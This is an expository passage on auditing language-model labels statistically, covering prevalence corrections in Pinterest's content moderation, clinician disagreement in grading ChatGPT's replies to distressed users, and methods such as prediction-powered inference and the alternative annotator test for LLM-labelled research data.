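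To estimate a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 points at 95% confidence, the auditor would need

1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002² ≈ 96,000

hand-labelled harmless items. The corrected prevalence could still be anywhere from about 0.08% to 0.12%. With 3,000 harmless items and three false positives among them, the 95% interval for *f* would run from 0.02% to 0.29%, and the corrected prevalence could be anything from 0.19% to less than zero. Negative results do occur. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommended titles that do not exist in a catalogue, one estimate of specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) was based on just three labels. Three of the four figures corrected with it were negative.

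An auditor who had people label 96,000 randomly drawn views could also estimate the prevalence to within 0.02 points from those labels alone, without the language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the condition under which corrected model labels give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven models tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, met this condition. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini met it.

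The auditor can save a lot of work by having people read mostly items that the model labelled violating, since these include every false positive. In the example, 53% of these labels are wrong. Reading about 90 of the views labelled violating, drawn at random, would establish that share to within about 10 percentage points, which puts false positives at 0.10% of all views, give or take 0.02 points. The model would have to label about 47,000 views to find those 90, but running it costs little.

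Measuring the violations that the model misses would still require a great deal of reading, as with the earlier estimates of recall. These violations make up 0.01% of all views. To show that they add no more than 0.02 percentage points to prevalence, people would have to read about 15,000 of the views that the model labelled harmless and find no violations. However, there is a 78% chance that they would find at least one.

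### Why the human subsample needs the same design

Pinterest draws the items that humans check from the same probability sample as the daily measurement and applies the same weights. This matters because the recall and false positive rate in the equation are averages over views, and a model may make more mistakes on popular items than on obscure ones.

Suppose that 1% of harmless items attract half of all harmless views, and the model mislabels 0.19% of these popular items and 0.01% of the others. Weighted by views, the false positive rate is 0.1%. A reviewer who sampled all harmless items with equal probability would estimate it at about 0.012%. The correction would then raise the measured prevalence from 0.190% to 0.198%, although the true prevalence is 0.1%.

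An error rate from the gold set would be even less suitable for correcting a prevalence figure. The experts deliberately include unusual and borderline examples, and the software that selects new candidates favours items unlike those already in the set. GPT-4.1's false positive rate on the adult-content gold set was at least 20%, since it was 20 points above a human reviewer's. If the model wrongly flagged ordinary views that often, Pinterest would measure a prevalence of around 20% or more for adult content even if almost none existed. The gold set is still useful for comparing models and prompts on difficult cases.

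### When Pinterest applies the correction

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues prefer to keep the main metric simple and monitor the model's recall and false positive rate over time. The company favours this approach when the false positive rate is far below the measured prevalence, and reserves the correction for policies where false positives could make up much of the total.

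This is reasonable for a company that mainly wants to track changes in prevalence. If true prevalence is 2%, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.01%, the measured figure is 1.81%. That is about a tenth too low, but if true prevalence halves, the measured figure almost exactly halves too. For rarer content, the correction matters more, and uncertainty in the false positive rate has a larger effect on the result.

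Outsiders cannot tell how much of Pinterest's measured prevalence comes from false positives, because the company keeps its prevalence levels and the model's absolute error rates confidential. The figures in the paper by Xu and colleagues are also altered for confidentiality. Pinterest's papers therefore provide much better evidence for the method than for any claim about how safe the platform is.

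### Reusing old hand labels

An auditor checking a fixed batch of posts needs only one set of hand labels, but Pinterest measures a new population every day. It cannot hand-label tens of thousands of items each time, so it has to decide how long it can rely on old hand labels.

The answer depends partly on the correction method. Prediction-powered inference, an alternative to Rogan-Gladen, takes the model's estimate and subtracts the average difference between the model's labels and people's labels on the hand-labelled items. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it gives more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Another method multiplies the share of items labelled violating by the model's precision, then adds the estimated share of items that are violations it missed. *Improving the output quality of official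 statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) notes that this method is always more accurate than Rogan-Gladen when the hand labels come from a fresh random sample, but becomes biased when prevalence changes.

Applying these formulas to the example shows the trade-off. The middle column gives the margin of error with 96,000 fresh hand labels. The last column shows what each method would report if true prevalence then doubled to 0.2% and the auditor kept using the old hand labels:

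| Method | Margin with fresh labels (percentage points) | Estimate after prevalence doubles to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | ±0.020 | 0.10% |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.023 | 0.20% |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.021 | 0.19% |
| Precision-based correction | ±0.015 | 0.14% |

The precision-based method gives wrong estimates when prevalence changes, because precision depends on prevalence. When violations become more common, a larger share of the items that the model flags are real violations, so the precision measured earlier is too low. The Rogan-Gladen estimator accounts for this change, as long as recall and the false positive rate have stayed the same.

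A language model's error rates may well change with the content it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The grader's recall minus its false positive rate, a measure of how well it told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. When Fiedler applied the grader's error rates on one model's answers to both models, a comparison ranked the two in the wrong order with high confidence. A platform could make a similar mistake by applying error rates measured on English posts to Hungarian ones, or those measured on last year's scams to this year's.

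### Drift and repeated audits

Measured prevalence can change because of the content or because of the labeller. If measured prevalence is 0.19% and Pinterest can detect a relative change of 6%, a model update that mislabelled one more harmless view in every 8,800 as violating would be enough to produce a detectable change. Pinterest finds that in many policy areas, daily fluctuations come less from sampling error than from the labelling and from changes in topics. Labelling more items with the same model would not remove those fluctuations.

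Tian and colleagues describe two checks that help separate the causes. Pinterest periodically reruns the same model and prompt on the same version of the gold set. Since the examples and their expert labels have not changed, a different result points to a technical fault or an unannounced change in the model. The company also tests the model on the newest gold-set items. A drop in performance on these suggests that the model handles new kinds of content less well.

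*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) formalises the use of a fixed test set. The current model regularly relabels a set of "anchor" items that have permanent human labels, and a betting test like the one used in election audits checks whether the difference between the model's labels and the human labels has changed. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another, the test attributed the change to the labeller in all 60 runs. When Li gave the labeller a stricter prompt, the test attributed the change to the labeller in 110 of 120 runs. Anchors become outdated, so they cannot show how a model handles a type of scam that appeared after people labelled them.

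Li also found that rerunning an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Pinterest alerts a member of staff when prevalence changes from one week to the next by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect. If sampling error were the only source of noise, about 0.5% of weekly comparisons would raise a false alarm, or roughly one every four years for each policy. Noise from the labelling would make false alarms more common.

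*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a different system in which people review about 300 items a week, with extra weight on new ones. The model passes if it scores no worse than two standard deviations below the average human rater. A weekly check of this size would catch a general decline in quality, but not a doubling of a false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. Even if all 300 items were harmless, they would contain less than one false positive on average at either rate.

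When Pinterest changes a policy, its experts relabel the existing gold set under the new rules, and the company counts how many items changed from harmless to violating or the reverse. It then tests the human reviewers and the models against the new labels. Pinterest also records which policy, prompt and model version produced each label, and periodically relabels older samples so that past and present figures are comparable.

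## ChatGPT conversations on which clinicians disagree

Pinterest's method depends on experts who can establish the right label for each item. When OpenAI asked clinicians to grade ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, the clinicians disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time. Some of the disputed replies may have no correct grade. An auditor has to choose how to score them, and in the worked example below, that choice changes a machine's apparent error rate from 10% to 40%.

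### Detecting a conversation

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show three kinds of distress:

| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

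The categories overlap, and the two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week. If the 2025 shares still held, 0.15% of those users would be at least 1.5 million people. But OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially, and it does not appear to have revised them since. Its May update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes improvements in recognising risk but gives no new user shares.

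OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives for its detection system to find a useful share of the real cases. As with Pinterest's rare categories, even a low false positive rate could greatly inflate the estimates. OpenAI does not give the system's precision or recall, or say whether it corrected the estimates for errors.

An auditor could have clinicians label a random sample of conversations and compare their labels with the system's, but the clinicians would need the same information as the system. Since the May update, ChatGPT has been able to use "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user wrote in earlier conversations. A clinician who saw only the latest conversation might reasonably call it harmless, and the audit would record a discrepancy.

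Clinicians may also struggle to recognise risk from text. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had language models play users with an assigned level of suicide risk. Clinicians who read the conversations chose the assigned level in 72% of 208 ratings, and in 53 of the 59 mismatches they rated the risk lower than assigned. The clinicians may have missed signs of danger, or the simulated users may not have shown any.

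Psychiatric diagnosis is even harder. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose patients from written cases. Pairs of doctors agreed about 55% of the time, and 66% of the diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis. The doctors did worst on schizophrenia and related disorders. OpenAI's system only has to detect possible signs of psychosis, which should be easier than choosing a diagnosis, but clinicians would probably disagree about some of those too.

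### Grading a reply

OpenAI measured agreement among clinicians on a different task, judging whether ChatGPT's reply was desirable. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI gives no agreement figure for detecting these conversations.

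OpenAI also uses language models to grade replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The test cases are deliberately difficult, so their error rates do not represent ordinary use. On the mental-health test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% between the August and October versions of GPT-5.

A comparison audit would treat these automatic grades as the machine records and the clinicians' grades of the same replies as the reference labels. OpenAI reports both kinds of grading but not how often they matched. Readers cannot infer the match rate from the reported improvements, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automatic grading compared it with an earlier GPT-5.

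### Agreement beyond chance

Two clinicians who graded replies at random would still agree on many of them. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. The best-known measure for two people is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

Suppose two clinicians agree on 74 of 100 replies, the middle of OpenAI's range. If each finds half of the replies undesirable, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%, and kappa is 0.24/0.50 = 0.48. If each finds only 20% undesirable, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa is 0.06/0.32, or about 0.19. OpenAI calls its clinicians' reliability "fair", which on a widely used scale means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, but it publishes only the raw agreement percentages.

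Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely in practice. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and two experts judged whether counselling replies were harmful. The model agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of the replies, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of reviewers. *Development and psychometric evaluation of the Decision Tool Anxiety Disorders*, a study of a checklist for referring patients to specialists, reports 98% agreement on whether patients were acutely suicidal or self-destructive, with an alpha of 0.79. Agreement on whether earlier specialist treatment had failed was lower, at 92%, but alpha was higher, at 0.84. When a problem is rare, two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time, even if they are not good at recognising it.

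### Experts with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) investigated why experts disagree. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then used the same detailed five-point scales to grade 360 replies by language models to invented messages about mental health. Even so, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

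The psychiatrists differed most on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a good reply had to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

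Disagreement between psychiatrists is different from a wrong reference label. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics' coders disagreed about an injury, a call to the employer could often supply the missing fact. No further fact about ChatGPT's reply would show which psychiatrist was right. The earlier formula for wrong reference labels includes the reviewers' error rate, which is defined only if each item has a true label.

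Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such disagreements. That seems too strong in this case, because with one more sentence of guidance, all three psychiatrists could have known whether to require a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. The scoring guide that Bentley and colleagues tested has such a rule, which classes leaving this out as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm.

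Clinicians who used that guide were much more consistent. Three of them independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, and they were unanimous on 75% of the ratings (alpha 0.77). However, they all worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed the guide, and received training beforehand and feedback as they worked. Their agreement shows people can apply the guide consistently, but other clinicians might reject its rules. Even within this group, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

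An auditor should therefore measure agreement between people before testing the machine. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) did this for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. People applied the criteria with substantial agreement, and the researchers then used their consensus to test language models as graders. It would also help to have each clinician regrade some replies a few weeks later. Clinicians who changed their grades would be making slips or guessing, while those who consistently disagreed with their colleagues would probably be applying different standards.

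### Ten replies and three clinicians

Suppose three clinicians and an automatic grader judge ten replies:

| Reply | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| 4 and 5 | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| 6 | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good |
| 7 and 8 | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| 9 | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| 10 | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

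Any two clinicians agree 73% of the time on average, which is within OpenAI's range. The machine's apparent error rate depends on how the auditor handles the four disputed replies:

| Scoring rule | Machine's errors | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Replies 6 and 10 | 20% |
| Clinician A has the final word | Replies 6 and 9 | 20% |
| Clinician C has the final word | Replies 6, 7, 8 and 10 | 40% |
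| Leave out disputed replies | Reply 6, out of six | 17% |
| Accept either answer on disputed replies | Reply 6 | 10% |
| Average over the three clinicians | 8 of 30 comparisons | 27% |

**Majority vote** is simple, but it treats a 2–1 split as if it were unanimous. The result also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of all clinicians would call a reply bad, a random panel of three would call it good 35% of the time, and a panel of nine would do so 27% of the time.

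A larger panel drawn from the same group would also repeat that group's views. Jafari and colleagues cite research on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, which found that demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement among raters. They also cite work by Gordon and colleagues suggesting that experts often fail to settle disagreements among ordinary reviewers and add new ones that reflect their professional outlook. A majority verdict on whether a post is hate speech could therefore depend on whom the auditor recruits.

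**A written policy with a final arbiter** gives every item one answer and a reason for it. In the example, however, replacing Clinician A with Clinician C doubles the machine's error rate even though the machine is the same. The arbiter should publish the reasoning so that others can apply it to similar cases. This could be a lot of work. The earlier audit of Meta's precision needed about 1,300 removals, and the arbiter would have to settle about 500 of them if three moderators disagreed as often as OpenAI's clinicians did about replies.

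**A label for disputed items** is like recording ambiguous marks on ballots. The auditor doesn't have to invent a correct answer, but the label can make the machine look better than it is. In the example, a machine that called all four disputed replies good would have the same 10% error rate as one that called them all bad. Adding reviewers also creates more disputes. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of dissenting, three reviewers will split on 27% of items and ten reviewers on 65%. The auditor therefore has to fix the panel size in advance and publish the share of disputed items.

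Reporting disputed categories separately may be better than excusing the machine's answers in them. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported such categories separately in August 2026 when it tested how chatbots respond to simulated users in a mental-health crisis. Seven of its 14 categories cover behaviours that clinicians understand well in terms of their effects on people in crisis. The other seven cover less clear-cut behaviours, such as helping with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide.

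**The spread of human answers** preserves the most information. The auditor would report that the machine was wrong on one of the six unanimous replies and matched the minority on one of the four disputed ones. Averaging the error rate over all three clinicians instead gives 27%, but even a machine that always matched the majority would have an error rate of 13%, because no answer can agree with both sides of a dispute. No machine could therefore meet a claimed error rate of 2% under this rule.

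**Comparing the machine with the differences between people** supplies a more sensible standard. In the example, the clinicians differ from one another in 8 of 30 comparisons, exactly as often as the machine differs from them. The results in Bentley and colleagues' study were similar. Clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons with one another, and GPT-4o disagreed with them in 232 of 1,350. (The next section describes a formal version of this comparison, the alternative annotator test.)

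A machine can pass this test and still make serious mistakes. In the example, it approved reply 6, which every clinician considered bad. The four language models that Bentley and colleagues tested missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that were "high potential for harm" by clinician consensus. An auditor should therefore check clear cases and dangerous ones separately.

The sampling calculations from earlier sections work with whichever rule the auditor chooses. The betting test can handle an item on which the machine contradicts one reviewer out of three, just as it handles an invoice that is one-third wrong. The auditor has to set the scoring rule in advance, like the audit's other rules. Otherwise, the company could cite the 10% from the table while its critics cite the 40%.

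### Who decides what is correct

OpenAI measures ChatGPT's replies against "desired behavior under our taxonomies", its own detailed guides to sensitive conversations. There is a good case for letting a rule's owner define the correct answer, because a company has to choose one way for its product to behave even when experts disagree. If it claims that its classifier follows a published rule 98% of the time, an auditor can test that claim only by applying the same rule.

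The objection is that such an audit tests consistency rather than fairness. Suppose a company's policy required its chatbot to give a helpline number and end the conversation whenever a user mentioned suicide. A chatbot that always did so would have an error rate of zero. Yet one of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study warned that a safe but cold reply could make someone close the chat and never try again. Similarly, a classifier could perfectly enforce a ban on a slur, even when members of the targeted group use the word among themselves.

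Critics therefore want a standard from outside the company. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025) argues that international human rights give companies, regulators and civil society a common baseline for evaluating AI moderation. An outside standard would not remove the scoring problem, because people would still disagree about how human rights apply to a particular post. But it would stop the company from making its system look accurate by changing the rule.

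An auditor can test both claims with one sample by having some reviewers apply the company's rule while others apply an outside standard. If the classifier misapplies the company's rule on 2% of posts, the company can try to improve the classifier. If the outside reviewers reject the label the rule requires on another 10%, a more accurate classifier would not help, and the company would have to change or defend the rule.

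The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, is considering how to test language models used in moderation. It announced the inquiry on 1 October in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to publish guidance for the whole industry. It has asked the public how to test and audit such systems, and when they should pass a case to a person.

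When Meta announced its plans in March, the Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* objected to language models effectively deciding what speech stays up "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core". It called for regular audits of actual performance and independent oversight, whether people or AI do the moderating.

The Board could also serve as an arbiter in such audits. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes the Board as a body of 20 experts whose decisions on individual content are binding on Meta. Its members could hardly settle 500 disputed removals for every audit, but they could decide a few dozen typical ones and publish their reasons for the auditor's reviewers to follow. Meta would then have less control over which of its system's decisions count as mistakes.

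## Research datasets labelled by language models

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label every speech, news article or post in a collection, then analyse the labels as data. Some also hand-label a random sample of the collection and use the discrepancies between the human and model labels to correct their results, which is the same calculation used in a comparison audit. They are usually auditing their own data, and they care more about reliable findings than about judging the model. Many researchers skip this check. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 disregarded validation.

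### Correcting the model's average

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a million posts contain a personal attack. A language model labels all of them and finds attacks in 5.7%. People label a random sample of 1,000 and find 50 attacks, or 5%. In this sample, the model wrongly flagged 14 posts and missed 6 attacks, so it overcounted by eight posts, or 0.8 percentage points.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method mentioned in the Pinterest section. It subtracts this average discrepancy from the model's average over the whole collection:

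5.7% − 0.8% = 4.9%.

The model flagged 5.8% of the sample and 5.7% of the collection, so the sample probably contained slightly too many attacks. The corrected estimate is therefore a little below 5%.

The main benefit is a smaller margin of error. With *n* hand labels and *N* machine labels, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the discrepancies / *n* + variance of the machine labels / *N*).

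The second term is negligible for a million posts. A wrongly flagged post counts as +1, a missed attack as −1 and a match as 0, so a discrepancy rate of 2% gives a variance of about 0.02. The two margins are:

- hand labels alone: 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 1.35 percentage points
- hand labels and the model: 1.96 × √(0.02 / 1,000) = 0.88 percentage points

With hand labels alone, the researcher would need about 2,400 of them to reach a margin of 0.88 points.

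Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that for averages their method is the difference estimator from survey statistics. A forester, for example, might judge the timber in every tree by eye, measure a few trees exactly, and use the average difference to correct the total. The newer work extends the correction to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and assumes nothing about how the machine-learning model works. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applies the difference estimator to dollar totals in administrative records, choosing texts for hand-labelling in proportion to the money attached to them, much as financial auditors choose invoices.

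The correction can also widen the margin. In this example, it helps only if the discrepancy rate is below about 4.75%, which is the variance of the hand labels. If only 0.1% of posts contained attacks, the discrepancy rate would have to be below about 0.1%. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the machine labels by a factor that is close to 0 when they are uninformative. The factor plays the same role as β in the control variates used in financial audits. In the example, the best factor is about 0.75, which reduces the margin to 0.80 points.

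In large samples, this adjustment is never worse than using hand labels alone. But the researcher has to estimate the factor from the data, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the adjustment can be worse in small samples. It helps only if the correlation between machine and hand labels exceeds a level that depends on the number of hand labels.

The hand-labelled posts must also be new to the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if researchers train a model on the same examples they use to correct it, its errors look too small and the confidence intervals are too narrow. Rewriting a prompt until the model does well on the hand-labelled posts could have the same effect.

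### Why the error rate gains nothing

This method works for the share of attacks because the model's label is a good guess at the human label. To estimate the model's error rate the same way, the researcher would also need to guess whether each label is wrong, which can't be done from the labels themselves. If the researcher guesses that every label is right, the error rate before correction is 0%. The model got 20 of the 1,000 hand-labelled posts wrong, so the corrected estimate is 2%, give or take 0.87 percentage points. The hand-labelled sample would have given exactly the same answer without the other 999,000 labels.

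The 14 false positives and 6 missed attacks partly cancel in the average, but all 20 count towards the error rate, as with the scam classifier. A score that predicted which labels were wrong could narrow the estimate somewhat, as it did for invoices. Without such a score, an auditor testing a company's claimed error rate needs more hand labels.

### Hand-labelling what the model is unsure about

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) uses hand labels to correct the dataset itself. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 texts, will tolerate errors in up to 5% of them, and accepts a 5% risk of exceeding that limit. The model labels every text and gives each label an uncertainty score, for example by rating its own confidence. The researcher then ranks the texts from most to least certain.

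Experts then label a random sample of 1,000. For each possible cutoff, the researcher counts the model's errors among the sampled texts on the certain side, and calculates an upper bound on such errors as a share of the whole dataset:

| Keep the model's labels for | Model errors found among these | Share of the sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most certain 50% | 8 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
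| The most certain 70% | 20 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| The most certain 80% | 35 | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| The most certain 90% | 60 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| All texts | 120 | 12.0% | 13.8% |

The highest of these cutoffs with a bound below 5% is 80%. The experts therefore label all of the 2,000 least certain texts. Including the roughly 800 texts sampled from the more certain ones, they label about 2,800 texts instead of 10,000. The finished dataset is "probably approximately correct": with at least 95% probability, at most 5% of its labels are wrong.

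Researchers can try many cutoffs without the stricter confidence level that multiple tests normally require. Raising the cutoff can only add machine errors, so the true error rate first exceeds 5% at a single point. Researchers can go past that point only if the bound there is below the true error rate, which has at most a 5% chance.

Candès and colleagues compare their procedure to a risk-limiting audit because both collect enough human labels to meet a standard set in advance. An election audit that cannot confirm the winner leads to a full hand count, whereas this procedure sends only the uncertain texts to experts. If the scores were useless and the model often wrong, the experts would have to label nearly every text, as in a full hand count.

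The guarantee covers the finished dataset, not the model, whose own error rate in the example is about 12%. A platform that sent its least certain posts to human reviewers could use this method to bound the error rate of its final decisions, but not the error rate of its classifier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides injury records between software and staff in a similar way. An overall error tolerance also protects rare categories poorly, because a dataset that labelled every item harmless could meet it.

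Candès and colleagues tested the method on datasets that experts had already labelled, running it 1,000 times on each with a 5% error limit. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and an image classifier called ResNet-152 labelled the pictures. The last column gives the error rate that 95% of runs did not exceed:

| Task | Error rate of AI labels alone | Expert labels saved | Error rate of finished dataset |
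|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 14% | 4.1% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18% | 3.8% |
| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 21.7% | 60% | 4.7% |

The method kept errors within the promised limit, but its savings in expert labels on text were modest. A simpler rule, where experts label everything the model is at least 10% unsure about, saved 63% of the labels on global warming but left 10.1% errors. On political bias, the same rule met the limit and saved slightly more than the new method, but a researcher could not have known that in advance. Training a second system to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article raised the saving on political bias from 14% to 42%.

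### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Studies of how well language models label research data seem to contradict each other. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, found GPT "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators". Baumann and colleagues found that even good models often led to the wrong scientific conclusion. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a formal test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, and found that some can. These studies asked different questions and used different references:

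| Study | Question | Reference | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asirvatham and colleagues | Do the model's labels match people's? | Human labels from about 300 existing datasets | Median accuracy of 85% for the best models on over 1,000 yes-or-no tasks |
| Baumann and colleagues | Do the model's labels lead to the same conclusion? | Mostly human labels, without the items annotators disputed | Wrong conclusions on about 31% of hypotheses for the best models and 50% for the smallest |
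| Calderon and colleagues | Does the model match a group of people as well as one of its members does? | The other members of the group | At least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets |

Asirvatham and colleagues introduced GABRIEL, a free software package that asks GPT the same question about every text in a collection, such as how populist a speech is on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI funded the research, and two of the three authors worked there. Median accuracy on the yes-or-no tasks was 85%, but accuracy at the tenth percentile was only around 50% or slightly higher, so the median gives limited reassurance about any particular task.

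The claim that GPT is indistinguishable from people rests on 23 ratings, which cover the formality of sentences, the politeness of online comments and 21 features of countries' political systems. For each rating, the researchers compared how closely GPT-5 correlated with the average human rating and how closely one person correlated with the average of the others. GPT-5 did better on 13 ratings, worse on 3 and about the same on 7. The comparison may slightly favour GPT-5, because its ratings are compared with an average that includes one more person and is therefore less noisy.

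The study also found little evidence that GPT was reproducing memorised labels or relying on context. Accuracy was about the same on datasets released before and after the models' training ended. When the researchers removed the environmental content from invented speeches by Labour politicians, the average pro-environment rating fell from 94 to 2.

Baumann and colleagues tested what happens when researchers use labels from language models in a statistical analysis. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference where the reference labels did not, failed to produce one where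 the reference labels did, or reversed its direction. The 31% figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

High accuracy does not prevent this, because a model's errors may fall mostly in one group. Suppose people judge 20% of 1,000 Conservative sentences and 20% of 1,000 Labour sentences to be right-wing. A model labels the Labour sentences perfectly but wrongly labels another 50 Conservative sentences right-wing, perhaps because of their vocabulary. Its accuracy is 97.5%, but it labels 25% of the Conservative sentences right-wing and 20% of the Labour ones. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A dataset could contain these errors and still meet the 5% limit of Candès and colleagues.

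The experiment found signs of such systematic errors. Among the hypotheses where no difference existed, labels chosen at random produced a false one for 8%, and GPT-4o's labels did so for 26%. The higher rate suggests systematic errors because they can create differences, whereas random errors tend to hide them.

By choosing among the models and a few versions of each prompt, researchers who wanted a particular result could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. With only the seven best models, they could still have done so for 70%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their model and prompt before the analysis and report every combination they try. This serves the same purpose as freezing the machine records before an audit.

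This finding is compatible with a result from GABRIEL's tests. When Asirvatham and colleagues rewrote the prompt in 100 ways, ratings of presidential speeches still correlated closely with the originals, at between 0.76 and 0.98 depending on the attribute. Small changes in many labels barely affect a correlation but can push a borderline result across the threshold for significance. Baumann and colleagues also found that, on average, giving examples or more detail in the prompt made little difference to the risk.

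The error rate of current research could be higher or lower than 31%. The reference result is an estimate, and a second team of human labellers would also have reversed some borderline findings. The tests covered no models newer than GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But the tests left out texts on which annotators disagreed, which may have made the task easier than real research.

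Hand labels helped. Statistical corrections related to prediction-powered inference used them to reduce the rate of false differences to roughly the expected 5%, but missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than an uncorrected mixture of human and machine labels did. On average, the best strategy was to analyse 1,000 hand labels and ignore the model's labels, but this still led to the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time.

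### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

The test by Calderon and colleagues compares a model with human labellers and doesn't require a correct answer for each item. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees more with the others. The researcher repeats this for each person and runs a significance test on each comparison. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people. Because human labels cost more, the researcher can let the model win even if it agrees with the others slightly less often than the person does.

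The ten chatbot replies in the previous section show how this works. With Clinician A set aside, the machine does better than A on reply 9, where it agrees with B and C but A does not. A does better on reply 6, which all three clinicians considered bad but the machine approved. A and the machine tie on the other eight. Clinician B does better than the machine on one reply and never worse. Clinician C does better on one and worse on two.

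Ten replies are too few for the test, but suppose 100 replies followed the same pattern. With no allowance, the machine would not win against anyone. With an allowance of 0.1 (ten percentage points), it would win against A and C and pass, even though it had approved ten replies that every clinician considered bad.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to datasets in which different people labelled different items. It compares how well human panels agree before and after a model replaces one member. Models passed in about half of the real-world setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. Baumann and colleagues found that models could pass the original test and still produce labels that led to wrong conclusions.

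### When the hand labels are wrong

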